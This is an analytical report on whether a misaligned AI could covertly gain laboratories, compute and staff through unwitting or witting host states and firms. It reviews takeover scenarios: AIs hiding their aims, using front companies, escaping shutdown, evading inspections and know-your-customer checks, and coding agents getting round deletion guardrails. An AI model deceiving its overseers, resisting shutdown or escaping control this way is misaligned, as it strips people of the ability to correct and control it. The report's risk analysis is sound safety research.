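# Could a misaligned AI secretly obtain state resources before it could overpower anyone?

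## What is the worry, and what would have to be true?

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think a future AI system could have its own aims while still being too weak to win an open conflict with humanity. They argue that it could grow stronger by working through human institutions. A small state, a company or a contractor would give it laboratories, computing power and labour. Nobody outside would notice what the work was for, and the people doing it might not know either. By the time anyone found out, the AI would be too strong to stop.

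The argument begins with a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers use the word more loosely. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the rival meanings of "alignment", notes that for some, any AI that does its task badly is misaligned, including a chatbot that makes up facts. Others apply the word to a system that works as designed but harms society, such as a recommender that polarises its users. The worry about secret programmes depends on a stronger sense of the word, in which the system steers towards outcomes in the world that people do not want. Such a system need not be hostile, since an AI could harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out.

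The idea of a secret build-up goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an AI takeover in four phases in *Superintelligence* (2014). First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. Second, it improves itself until it far surpasses people. Third, it prepares in secret, hiding how capable it has become and pretending to be docile while it earns money, buys computing power and recruits human helpers. Fourth, it acts openly, once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom calls a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. The covert phase is the period before an AI has this advantage, when it gathers resources and hides its aims because it would lose an open conflict.

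Bostrom's AI is already far more intelligent than any human when it starts to hide, and he thought that one pliable accomplice would probably be all the help it needed. An AI closer to the human level would need more. It would need a host institution (a government, firm or contractor) whose money, sites, staff or legal standing it could use, perhaps to set up what the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Bostrom also observed that an AI's parts can be perfectly loyal, so it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or poach. An AI that depends on a host loses that advantage, because a ministry or company has plenty of such employees.

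A witting host knows that an AI with its own aims directs the work. Rendall and colleagues quote an example from Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending its source code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, and promising them world domination in return. An unwitting host doesn't know that the AI has its own aims and directs the work. It may mistake the AI for an ordinary customer or investor, or it may know that an AI is planning the work but wrongly believe that the AI is obedient. The second mistake becomes easier to make as organisations give more real work to AI systems, because an AI in charge of a research plan then seems normal.

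### Why a weak AI would hide

An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has power and resources and nobody can interfere. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) set out its standard form in *Misalignment or misuse?*. But people who learned that a system was gathering resources for purposes they rejected would try to shut it down or retrain it, so a system that understood this would have a reason to gather them secretly. Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an AI with sufficiently long-term objectives might keep behaving well long after its developers release it, because seeking power openly is not yet worth the risk of detection.

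A little algebra makes the reasoning clearer. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning if it acts openly today, *q* its chance if it builds up strength first, and *d* the chance that someone exposes it in the meantime. If exposure ends its hopes and delay costs it nothing, hiding beats open conflict whenever

(1 − *d*) × *q* > *p*.

For an AI that would almost certainly lose today, *p* is close to zero, so the inequality holds even when exposure is likely. That is the whole case for hiding, and it is strong, but it compares only two options. The AI could also cooperate permanently and settle for whatever people allow it. If that is worth *c* to the AI, on a scale where exposure is worth 0 and victory is worth 1, then hiding is the best option only if (1 − *d*) × *q* is also greater than *c*. An AI whose aims people would largely satisfy anyway has little reason to run a secret programme.

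In a related objection, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that seizing extreme amounts of power has downsides as well as benefits, and that a moderate amount would serve many goals about as well. They reply that more power always helps with open-ended goals ("maximise pleasure", as against "have fun tonight"), and that a takeover would have only small downsides for an AI sufficiently superior to people. Only the first part of this reply carries over to a weaker AI, because an AI that would lose an open conflict cannot take over with so little downside. Sharadin's objection is therefore stronger here than in the usual debate about superintelligence.

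The IAI magazine essay *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that patiently makes itself indispensable until people can no longer resist it. Rendall and colleagues describe a reason it might act sooner. People may fear that an AI is about to gain the upper hand, and the AI may expect them to shut it down, so each side has an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Waiting also gives developers time to replace the AI with a newer one that may not share its aims. Hiding for decades therefore makes sense only if the AI expects to be safe where it is, and it may not expect that while it needs a host to get anything built.

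### Coups and open handovers

People could also use obedient AI to seize power for themselves. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three things that would make it easier for heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies to stage a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for their own use.

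In all three cases the AI does what some human wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the same distinction between a "takeover catastrophe", which comes from an AI with the wrong goals, and a "misuse catastrophe", which comes from an AI that faithfully serves people with bad ones. The difference matters to an investigator because a secretly loyal AI serves a person who gains from the scheme, has a motive and can be questioned. With a misaligned AI, the only people involved may be staff who think they are doing something else.

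The two dangers can occur together. A would-be dictator might rely on an AI that only seems obedient, and so unknowingly help it gain power. The Forethought report acknowledges that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves.

Societies might also hand control to AI without any secret programme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats a gradual loss of control as the most likely kind, with AI models gaining influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. Customs officers and inspectors would then have nothing to look for, because people would be transferring control openly. The patient AI in the magazine essay is an intermediate case, because everyone can see the growing dependence and only the purpose is hidden. The worry in this report differs from both because the AI would hide its purpose and its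 build-up of resources.

### Five conditions

For a misaligned AI to gain a decisive advantage by way of a host, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The AI has aims its developers would reject, and it can pursue them over months or years.
2. It needs physical capacity, such as laboratories, equipment, materials and staff, that it does not have.
3. A host supplies that capacity, wittingly or not.
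4. The work stays unrecognised for long enough.
5. The result gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage.

The condition about aims combines several claims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper that compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, divides the phrase "covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals" into three: that an AI has goals that differ from human ones, that it tends to pursue them on its own initiative, and that it knows they differ and uses subterfuge to hide them. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) records coding agents that got round guardrails against deleting files, but those agents were trying to finish the task in front of them. Keeping one aim hidden through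 a year of dealings with suppliers, officials and auditors is much more demanding. Carlsmith, who takes the overall danger seriously, likewise calls pretended alignment "a fairly specific behavior" that only some patterns of incentives would produce.

Unlike the other four conditions, the need for physical capacity could fail to hold without making people any safer. An AI that could get everything it needed through software, or by taking over existing robots, would need neither a host nor a secret programme. Carlsmith thinks an AI may well need more than that, because some kinds of science require laboratories, workers and experiments, and therefore time.

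Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI might obtain human labour. Only coercion is unusual. Firms and governments respond to the other three every day, so we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that some would help an AI.

"Long enough" in the fourth condition means that the programme must finish before an outsider confidently identifies it. The detection lag is the time from the programme's start to that identification. Outsiders might also identify a programme but be wrong about who is behind it. An intelligence agency that discovered an undeclared laboratory would probably suspect a government or a smuggling ring before it suspected an AI. That mistake would help the AI only if it weakened the response, since a raid on a suspected weapons site closes the site whoever is behind it.

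Finally, the result has to be decisive, which is hard to achieve. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers competed over in the twentieth century and found that the runner-up trailed by about one to 60 months. None of those leads let its holder dominate the world. An AI would need a bigger lead, or a technology that turns a short lead into a permanent one. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that misaligned power-seeking would disempower humanity, even if it had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage.

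### Chains and alternatives

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes fault trees, a standard engineering method for handling arguments of this kind. The nuclear industry uses them to trace how a system can fail. An AND gate means several things must all go wrong, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied the method to superintelligence. Its diagrams include gates marked "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which combination of safety measures would make an AI's goals safe.

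The five conditions sit under an AND gate, so their probabilities multiply, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith did this for a broader argument with six premises, running from the feasibility of powerful AI to existential catastrophe by 2070:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

All six of his estimates are at least 40%, but their product is small. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

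An invented example, not an estimate, shows how alternative routes change the overall probability. If each of the five conditions has a probability of 0.5, a single route, such as one through a small state, has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3%.

Now suppose the AI has three possible hosts: the state, a firm and a contractor. Its aims, its need for physical capacity and the value of the result are the same for every host, and only the availability of help and secrecy varies. For any one host, the chance that the AI gets both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the three cases are independent, the chance that it gets both from at least one host is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. Multiplying by 0.125 for the three shared conditions gives about 7%, more than double the figure for a single host. Adding hosts would raise the total, but never above 12.5%, because every route depends on the shared conditions.

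Independence is a generous assumption, because the same skill at persuasion might win over all three hosts or none. The extra routes would then add little, and the total would fall back towards 3%. Using several hosts at once also creates a risk that the exposure of one programme would lead investigators to the others. All three would then have to stay hidden, and the chance of that in the example is one in eight, compared with one in two for a single programme.

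Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead in two ways. People may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps makes it look weaker. He adds that his own product is a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. The product of the five conditions' probabilities is likewise a lower bound on the danger from misaligned AI, because it covers only the danger from hidden programmes inside host institutions.

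## What do the published scenarios describe?

Since 2022, several writers on AI risk have published stories or sketches in which AI systems take over with the help of human institutions. In some, the institutions don't know what they are helping with, while in others governments openly hand over factories and military work.

### Property that officially belongs to people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He assumes that training the first such system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then provide 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. He also assumes that the copies want to overthrow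 humanity and would cooperate to do it, and leaves the reasons for other essays.

If people realised what the AI copies in data centres were planning, they could shut down the few places where most of the servers stand. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", meaning property they control, where they can safely run servers and factories and do research. Human allies could provide one by making money from the AIs' inventions, then renting servers and buying property in their own names. The AIs might win these allies over with deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover. A company that runs huge numbers of AIs could also become the headquarters without knowing it, if the AIs only appeared to be working for the company. Or the AIs could make a deal with a government to help defend some territory.

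Karnofsky gives several reasons to think the authorities would respond slowly. A headquarters that officially belonged to people would be hard to detect and act against. Later it might have enough destructive power and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Outsiders would see that the AIs there wanted autonomy and were gathering resources, but could still misjudge how serious the threat was. The AIs could also spread over several sites. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but compares them to those before a civil war, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

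This headquarters is therefore secret only at first. Human ownership hides it while it is weak, and afterwards it relies on deterrence and other people's doubts. An AI that would lose an open conflict depends entirely on the early stage, which Karnofsky says the least about. He does not estimate how long this stage would last or explain how a site with factories would go unnoticed during it.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately keep human-level AI scarce. A single AI might then make a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies and earn money until the allies were running a great many AIs. To an outsider, this could look like a group of people renting servers for computerised trading. That disguise is good because people do rent servers for that purpose, but it wouldn't explain a laboratory.

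### Staff who think they work for a start-up

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025), a short story by an AI safety researcher, an AI called U3 earns money from remote jobs and financial trades and uses it to set up several biotechnology start-ups. These are front companies, but they have real employees, a real board of directors and full legal standing. U3 appears on video calls as the chief executive. Laboratory staff wear headsets that record what they see, and they receive instructions through earbuds. Nobody finds this strange, because a popular commercial assistant has already made it normal to take directions from an AI.

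The staff in Clymer's scenario believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. When an experiment has an alarming result, they conclude that something has gone wrong with the treatment. A reader objected in the comments that people could not do such work without realising what it was. This is a serious objection, because the plot works only if every staff member keeps misreading the evidence for months. A single worker who took the result to a regulator could end the scheme at that laboratory.

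U3 also has other hosts. Foreign intelligence services want the AI for themselves, and one of them obtains a copy through an informant, without realising that U3 intended this. Within months U3 is running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia. These hosts know they are running U3 but wrongly expect it to serve them. They would probably also keep quiet about having it, to hide the theft.

In Clymer's story, the AI, U3, attracts some suspicion. An employee of its developer goes to the press, and rival companies' AI systems warn that U3 is misaligned. Officials ignore the warnings because the rivals would profit if the leading company had to slow down. The programme survives partly because U3 hides evidence and partly because people disbelieve the evidence that does emerge.

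### Governments that know an AI is in charge

*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a month-by-month scenario by a forecasting group, describes an AI that works for a fictional American company, becomes misaligned during training and never escapes. In a footnote, the group explains that escape is possible but not the most likely course, because someone would eventually notice, and the AI would lose more from being caught than it gained by escaping. The group gives three reasons why it could be wrong. The AI might find it hard to build a successor that shares its aims. Its developers might be too rushed to punish an escape properly. Copies outside the data centre could also act faster, since they would not need human approval.

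The company's researchers find signs of deception the same month the AI appears, and a whistleblower leaks their memo a month later. A committee of company managers and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, mainly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the successor wins the trust of ministers, generals and members of Congress.

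In one published scenario, the United States and China have each set up special economic zones by 2028, where an AI acts as central planner and the government waives the usual regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for the high salaries. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month, and in 2030 the AIs take over.

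Both governments know that an AI runs the zones, but they are unwitting hosts because they believe it is obedient. The AI therefore doesn't need a front company or false purchase orders. AI Futures Project argues that it wouldn't need to be extraordinarily persuasive either, and that the plot would still work if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. But its research ability would still matter, because officials give it so much in return for research far beyond what people can do, and a weaker system would have less to offer them.

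A later story by the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), comes closest to the idea of an AI that shelters with a small state. In it, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 learns that its developer may shut it down. It regards escaping alone as a last resort, since that would leave it with little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead it lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with China's leading AI. The American president orders Agent-4's shutdown, and the Chinese company that has the stolen copy freezes it too, but some copies escape first.

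Agent-4 then makes itself available to anyone with enough computers and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It concedes that they have reason to distrust it, but promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. More than a dozen governments, including Brazil, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, begin to use it for low-stakes tasks.

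The United States responds within weeks by threatening any country that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for governments that let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4, and it gives close allies a limited vote on how it develops AI. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner still gain influence over a good deal of military technology, but they put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Waiting would not help them, because the best American AI is improving faster than they are.

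So they negotiate, and Agent-4 accepts a quarter of the resources in space. This fits the reasoning about when an AI would settle for less than victory. If victory is worth 1 and value rises in proportion to resources, a quarter of space is worth 0.25 and a 10% chance of victory is worth 0.10. The gamble is worth even less to Agent-4 because it would have to share the victory with its partner.

### Escaped AIs that everyone knows about

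Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) branches off from the plot of *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when a developer publishes a model that can copy itself onto rented servers and keep running without human supervision. About 100,000 of these "rogue" AIs are operating by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. The public knows about them. Governments set up teams to hunt them down, starting with the most harmful, but cannot remove them all without shutting down most of the world's data centres.

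In the story, 70% of these AIs only earn money, and most of those pay it to the people or companies that released them. Another 20% started with resources from a state and carry out cyberwarfare. About 7% have miscellaneous aims, some of them kind, and 3% aim to cause destruction.

The hosts are mostly businesses. In one episode, a cloud provider notices odd patterns in several large accounts and realises that its customer may be an AI. The provider, or one of its employees, copies the AI and sells access to it rather than reporting it, because the authorities would probably confiscate it without compensation. Many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, while others welcome the extra labour. Governments also require cloud companies to run thorough know-your-customer checks on who is buying and why. Ånestrand expects that capable AIs would often get past these checks with help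 from people.

In the story, constant trouble from weak, escaped AIs keeps politicians interested in cooperation. The United States and China end up working together more closely than they do in *AI 2027*, and no AI wins in secret. Weak AIs that escape early and behave badly could therefore make it harder for a stronger one to hide later.

| Scenario | Host | Does the host know? | What is secret? | How long does it last? | What stops it? |
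|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Human allies, an AI company or a government | Some allies do; the company does not | Who controls the site, and later how dangerous it is | Not stated | Early shutdown of the main data centres might |
| Clymer | Biotechnology start-ups and intelligence services | No; the services know they have an AI but misjudge it | Almost everything, until the AI attacks | Months | Nothing |
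| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | The developer, then the American and Chinese governments | They know an AI is in charge, but not its aims | Only the aims | Almost three years | Nothing, once the committee votes to continue |
| AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | China's leading AI company, then more than a dozen governments | The governments know it has its own agenda, but not its real aims | The theft and the aims; the hosting is public | About three months | American computing power, a loyal AI and a deal |
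| Ånestrand | Cloud companies, private owners and some states | Often | Individual copies hide; their existence is public | No single secret period | Policing limits the worst AIs but does not remove them all |

### What a story can prove

A detailed story can show that a series of events is possible without contradiction, but not that it is likely. Each added detail makes the sequence less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing. Clymer acknowledges these limits, calling the story a "worst nightmare" rather than a prediction and warning that its guesses are "probably wildly off". Its timeline is already wrong, since it has governments collapsing during 2026.

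Clymer also admits that he was a 22-year-old programmer who had not seriously studied biology since high school. The laboratory chapters are therefore the weakest evidence in the story, although they bear most directly on whether an AI could run a secret research programme. AI Futures Project has a similar difficulty, and compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The group says it explored many other branches and is not particularly attached to the one it published.

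The scenarios are not independent evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, helped shape the 2026 story, and Clymer thanks him for conversations that inspired the 2025 one. Ånestrand started from *AI 2027*. Where the stories agree, for instance that an AI could easily earn money online, it may only be because the authors have been talking to one another.

Defenders can answer that writing a story out in full is a useful test because it exposes gaps that are hard to see in a general argument. In an online discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one participant challenged critics to write their own version in which the misaligned AIs fail, and predicted that they would run into problems. The challenge is fair, since critics may choose where their story branches off, or instead explain why the AIs would never win the trust of corporate and political leaders. AI Futures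 Project has since written a story in which misaligned AIs judge their chances of a takeover to be poor.

A bigger limitation is that most of the AIs in these scenarios are not weak. U3 works at about 1,000 times the speed of human experts by the time its programme is under way, and the AIs in *AI 2027* eventually outperform people in every field. Karnofsky and Ånestrand write about AIs closer to the human level, but Karnofsky's either are extremely numerous or face few other AIs, and Ånestrand's do not stay secret. None of the scenarios describes in detail how a small number of roughly human-level AIs could secretly build up laboratories and win.

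### Would states build the headquarters themselves?

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* (2022), a response to Karnofsky by a writer who claims no special expertise, argues that Karnofsky leaves out rivalry between states. The training run Karnofsky assumes would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices will fall, but the writer still expects governments to pay for such a system and direct its use. A government racing its rivals might well prefer drones, mines and surveillance to the open-ended scientific research Karnofsky has in mind.

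The response also gives reasons why the AIs' inventions might be slow to turn into power. A company has to refine prototypes, find components, run trials and win approval from regulators while its competitors lobby against it. It also has to organise its new workforce, and even 1,000 human office workers need careful management. Meanwhile, the first developer might have only six months to two years before others caught up.

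A partial answer to the point about speed is that the AIs might get money quickly. Karnofsky's AIs could trade on financial markets, which needs no factory, and according to the response itself, a company with valuable inventions could borrow against them or sell shares. Experiments and construction would still be slow, and even in Clymer's scenario, waiting for experiments is the AI's biggest bottleneck.

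*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* presents the headquarters as a greater danger than Karnofsky does. An AI would not have to persuade anyone to build it one, because states that feared sabotage would build protected sites for AI research themselves, much as the United States built its nuclear laboratories and the Soviet Union its closed cities. Such a site would have its own power supply and an isolated staff who might put their country's interests far above humanity's. If the AI inside became misaligned, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the site was protecting it from spies or from oversight.

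This makes it more plausible that the AI would have a headquarters, but less clear why it would need a secret purchasing campaign. This kind of host is also the most likely to guard the AI closely, and rival intelligence services would surely take more interest in a fortified state laboratory than in a biotechnology start-up.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between rival countries is no protection if AIs on different sides share an interest in defeating people and are willing to cooperate. Both AI Futures Project stories contain a bargain of this kind between an American and a Chinese AI. His argument fails, however, if one side's AI is loyal. In the 2026 story, the loyal American AI tells the White House about the whole negotiation, and the others settle in large part because this AI exists.

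Rivalry also affects whether anyone believes a warning. Competitors have the strongest motive to look for signs of misalignment, but officials have an obvious reason to discount their reports. In *AI 2027*, Chinese researchers make a case that frightens their own leader, who offers major concessions in return for a pause. The Americans refuse because they think they are winning.

### Hiding against growing

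Staying small helps an AI avoid notice, but to win it has to grow and improve, which takes computing power that other people can see it using or notice is missing. The published scenarios include this conflict. Clymer's escaped copies of U3 keep a low profile by limiting themselves to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. A single Chinese site in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has the equivalent of 5 million, or about 500 times as many. Ånestrand's rogue AIs have too little computing power to improve themselves much, and their heavy use of rented servers gives some of them away.

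In the inequality for hiding, (1 − *d*) × *q* > *p*, growth raises both *q*, the AI's chance of winning after a build-up, and *d*, its chance of being exposed along the way. With some invented numbers as an example, a cautious AI with *d* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1 has an overall chance of winning of 8%, and a reckless one with *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6 has 6%. One that grows at a moderate pace, with *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, has a 15% chance, still far below what it could expect if growth carried no risk. A cautious AI also cannot simply wait, because *q* falls as developers build better systems.

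The best reply is that the AI can grow in one place and hide in another. Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* (2025), a comparison of several takeover stories, points out that U3 does most of its improving inside its developer's own data centres. The developer pays for the chips and wants the AI to get better, so the growth looks like success. The escaped copies deal with the outside world and can stay few in number. This is a good answer for computing power, but it requires that the developer, which has the most reason and the best opportunity to look, never notices what its own AI is doing during this period.

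In *AI 2027*, the AI instead acquires resources openly and hides only its aims, so counting its chips or inspecting its factories would not reveal what it is hiding. But it must keep the trust of the people who gave it the chips and factories, and it soon comes within two votes of losing that trust.

An AI might also move too fast to need much secrecy. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, one of the older stories that Ånestrand compares, an escaped AI seizes a vast amount of computing power and wipes out humanity within a month of its arrival. Such an AI would hardly need a host, and it would not be weak long enough to have much of a covert phase.

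The conflict is milder for laboratories than for computing power. Clymer's start-ups are registered companies, and a well-funded biotechnology company is expected to buy equipment and hire people. It can grow openly as long as its purpose stays hidden, but each new employee, supplier or regulator may ask what the work is for.

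## Why would an AI need laboratories, factories and people?

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* (2026). Nobody had to build or measure anything, because a computer could check every line, so an AI that needed only results like this would not need a host institution.

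An AI needs only compute to write a program, run it and see within seconds whether it works. For new materials, medicines and machines, it would need laboratories to make and test them, factories to produce them in large numbers, and people to do whatever the equipment in both cannot. An AI that wanted to manage without human cooperation would also have to keep power stations running and replace its worn-out chips.

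### What an AI can work out without a laboratory

Even in protein design, where AI systems now do most of the thinking, it takes a laboratory to find out whether a design works. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how the company's general-purpose models had used reasoning and code to design proteins intended to bind, or stick, to a chosen target molecule, which is how many medicines work. Laboratory tests then found evidence of binding across five targets.

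*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger test by Anthropic. Two Claude models received the names of 16 target proteins, a guide of about 16,000 words and a budget for rented computers. In sessions of 24 to 48 hours, they researched the targets, installed open-source design programs and returned 30 ranked designs per target. People chose the targets, ordered the designed proteins and interpreted the data, but made no design decisions. Two contract laboratories, in Switzerland and California, made the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets.

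Of the 1,320 designs that the laboratories could properly test, 354 (27%) bound to their target. Even among the designs that Claude had ranked first, only 49% did. One laboratory could not produce 61 of the designs, and 120 more gave no usable result because their target clumped together during the test.

Good design still saves a lot of laboratory work. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects had to screen between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that bound to their target, while recent methods need to screen only tens or hundreds. With fewer tests to run, an AI working in secret could use a smaller laboratory and place fewer orders.

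Simulation may remove more of the testing. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes AI agents that run a complex materials simulation from start to finish, making the method available to many more scientists. But people can trust a simulation only after comparing it with experiments. Before its protein campaigns, Anthropic tested its prediction programs on 3,532 older designs, of which 391 had bound. On a scale where 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, the best program in an earlier comparison had scored 0.55, and Anthropic's combination of programs scored 0.65. This is an improvement, but still far from a substitute for laboratory testing. Calculating either score also required laboratories to have already made and tested the 3,532 designs.

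### What people do in an automated laboratory

An AI can also direct the experiments if robots do the physical work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins outside living cells more cheaply. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. Once GPT-5 had a web browser, a computer for data analysis and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to bring the cost 40% below the previous best.

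That is about three weeks a round, although a reaction of this kind can give a result the same day. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures. OpenAI found that many mixtures behaved differently in the robots' small wells than in test tubes, partly because they got less oxygen in the wells. The result covers one protein and one production system.

Robots in the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, make and test new materials through the night with nobody in the room. The lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). People decide what to investigate. When a rack jams or a powder runs out, the work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that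 the robots could start it.

The A-Lab has also shown that fast results can be wrong. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They corrected their paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. An AI working in secret would have no outside scientists to catch such mistakes.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that projects like these "do not establish an unattended general scientist". It cites a 2025 *Nature Communications* study that found that AI systems' ability to answer questions about a field did not reliably carry over to laboratory work.

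Even a small amount of manual work can limit how much an AI speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, made up of 50 weeks of thinking, 45 weeks of experiments and 5 weeks of repairs and other manual work. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would still need about 50 weeks. If a laboratory like the A-Lab also ran the experiments 100 times faster, the project would take about five and a half weeks, five of them for manual work. An AI trying to finish quickly would therefore want good technicians even in a laboratory full of robots.

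### How long will the limit last?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the physical limit to loosen quickly once superintelligent AI exists. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he imagines a very wealthy AI company buying car factories, or partnering with their owners, and converting the factories to make robots, which need similar parts and materials. At first the company would employ millions of people. An AI could watch through an unskilled worker's phone and explain where each part goes. Robots would then take over more of the work and build more factories, which would build more robots.

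Kokotajlo concedes that mass-producing the robots would be "more of a bottleneck" than learning to control them. But he points out that AI companies already increase their training compute about threefold a year without any wartime effort, and he expects a superintelligent AI directing a war economy to do substantially better. He also argues that a robot economy could physically double every few weeks, because grass can do so on sunlight and a little water. This comparison is weak evidence about timing. Grass evolved over a very long time, and nobody knows how long it would take to design a machine that copies itself so easily, even with superintelligent help.

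In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) also take an AI takeover seriously but expect much slower growth. They argue that once machines can do all valuable work, output could eventually grow about as fast as computing hardware improves, which they put at 20–30% a year based on past trends. Even that rate assumes that energy and other equipment never run short.

The gap between these rates is enormous. Here is how long each would take to turn a thousand robots into a billion:

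| Growth rate | Basis | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every three weeks | Kokotajlo's comparison with grass | About 14 months |
| Tripling every year | Kokotajlo's figure for AI training compute | About 13 years |
| 20–30% a year | Growiec and Prettner's figure for computing hardware | About 53 to 76 years |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring a sudden break with the past. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They expect adoption to be slow and uncertain, and they find electricity an encouraging precedent because factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

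Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate their argument and explain why they see little middle ground between it and *AI 2027*. They also warn that readers who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Their argument is mostly about how long people take to put AI to use, so neither a weak model nor the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much evidence for or against it. A better test would be how soon AI-designed products move from the laboratory to factories.

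When Narayanan discussed these limits with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in 2025, he focused on people's behaviour and O'Reilly more on physical obstacles. Cars transformed the economy only after others had built better roads, tyres and brakes and a network to refine and distribute petrol. AI companies now have to wait for chips, data centres and electricity.

For a hidden programme, O'Reilly's obstacles, which slow construction, matter more than Narayanan's, which slow adoption across the economy. An AI could get around slow adoption by finding one eager firm or ministry, but that host would still have to wait for its equipment and power supply.

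Kokotajlo's fast route would not help a weak AI much either. It requires a superintelligence to direct the work, and everyone would notice the converted car factories and the millions of new employees. The projects at Ginkgo and Berkeley support Kokotajlo's point that automation can greatly speed up small, repetitive experiments, but they are not evidence that anyone could build factories nearly as fast as he envisions.

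### Would an AI need to hide its laboratory?

People are already building laboratories for AI systems to use. Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry has 60,000 square feet of laboratory space and more than 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a paper on automated chemistry. The foundry's software turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands for the instruments. Another research team has built seven automated laboratories and, in one demonstration, tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Argonne, a United States government laboratory, runs simulations with AI agents.

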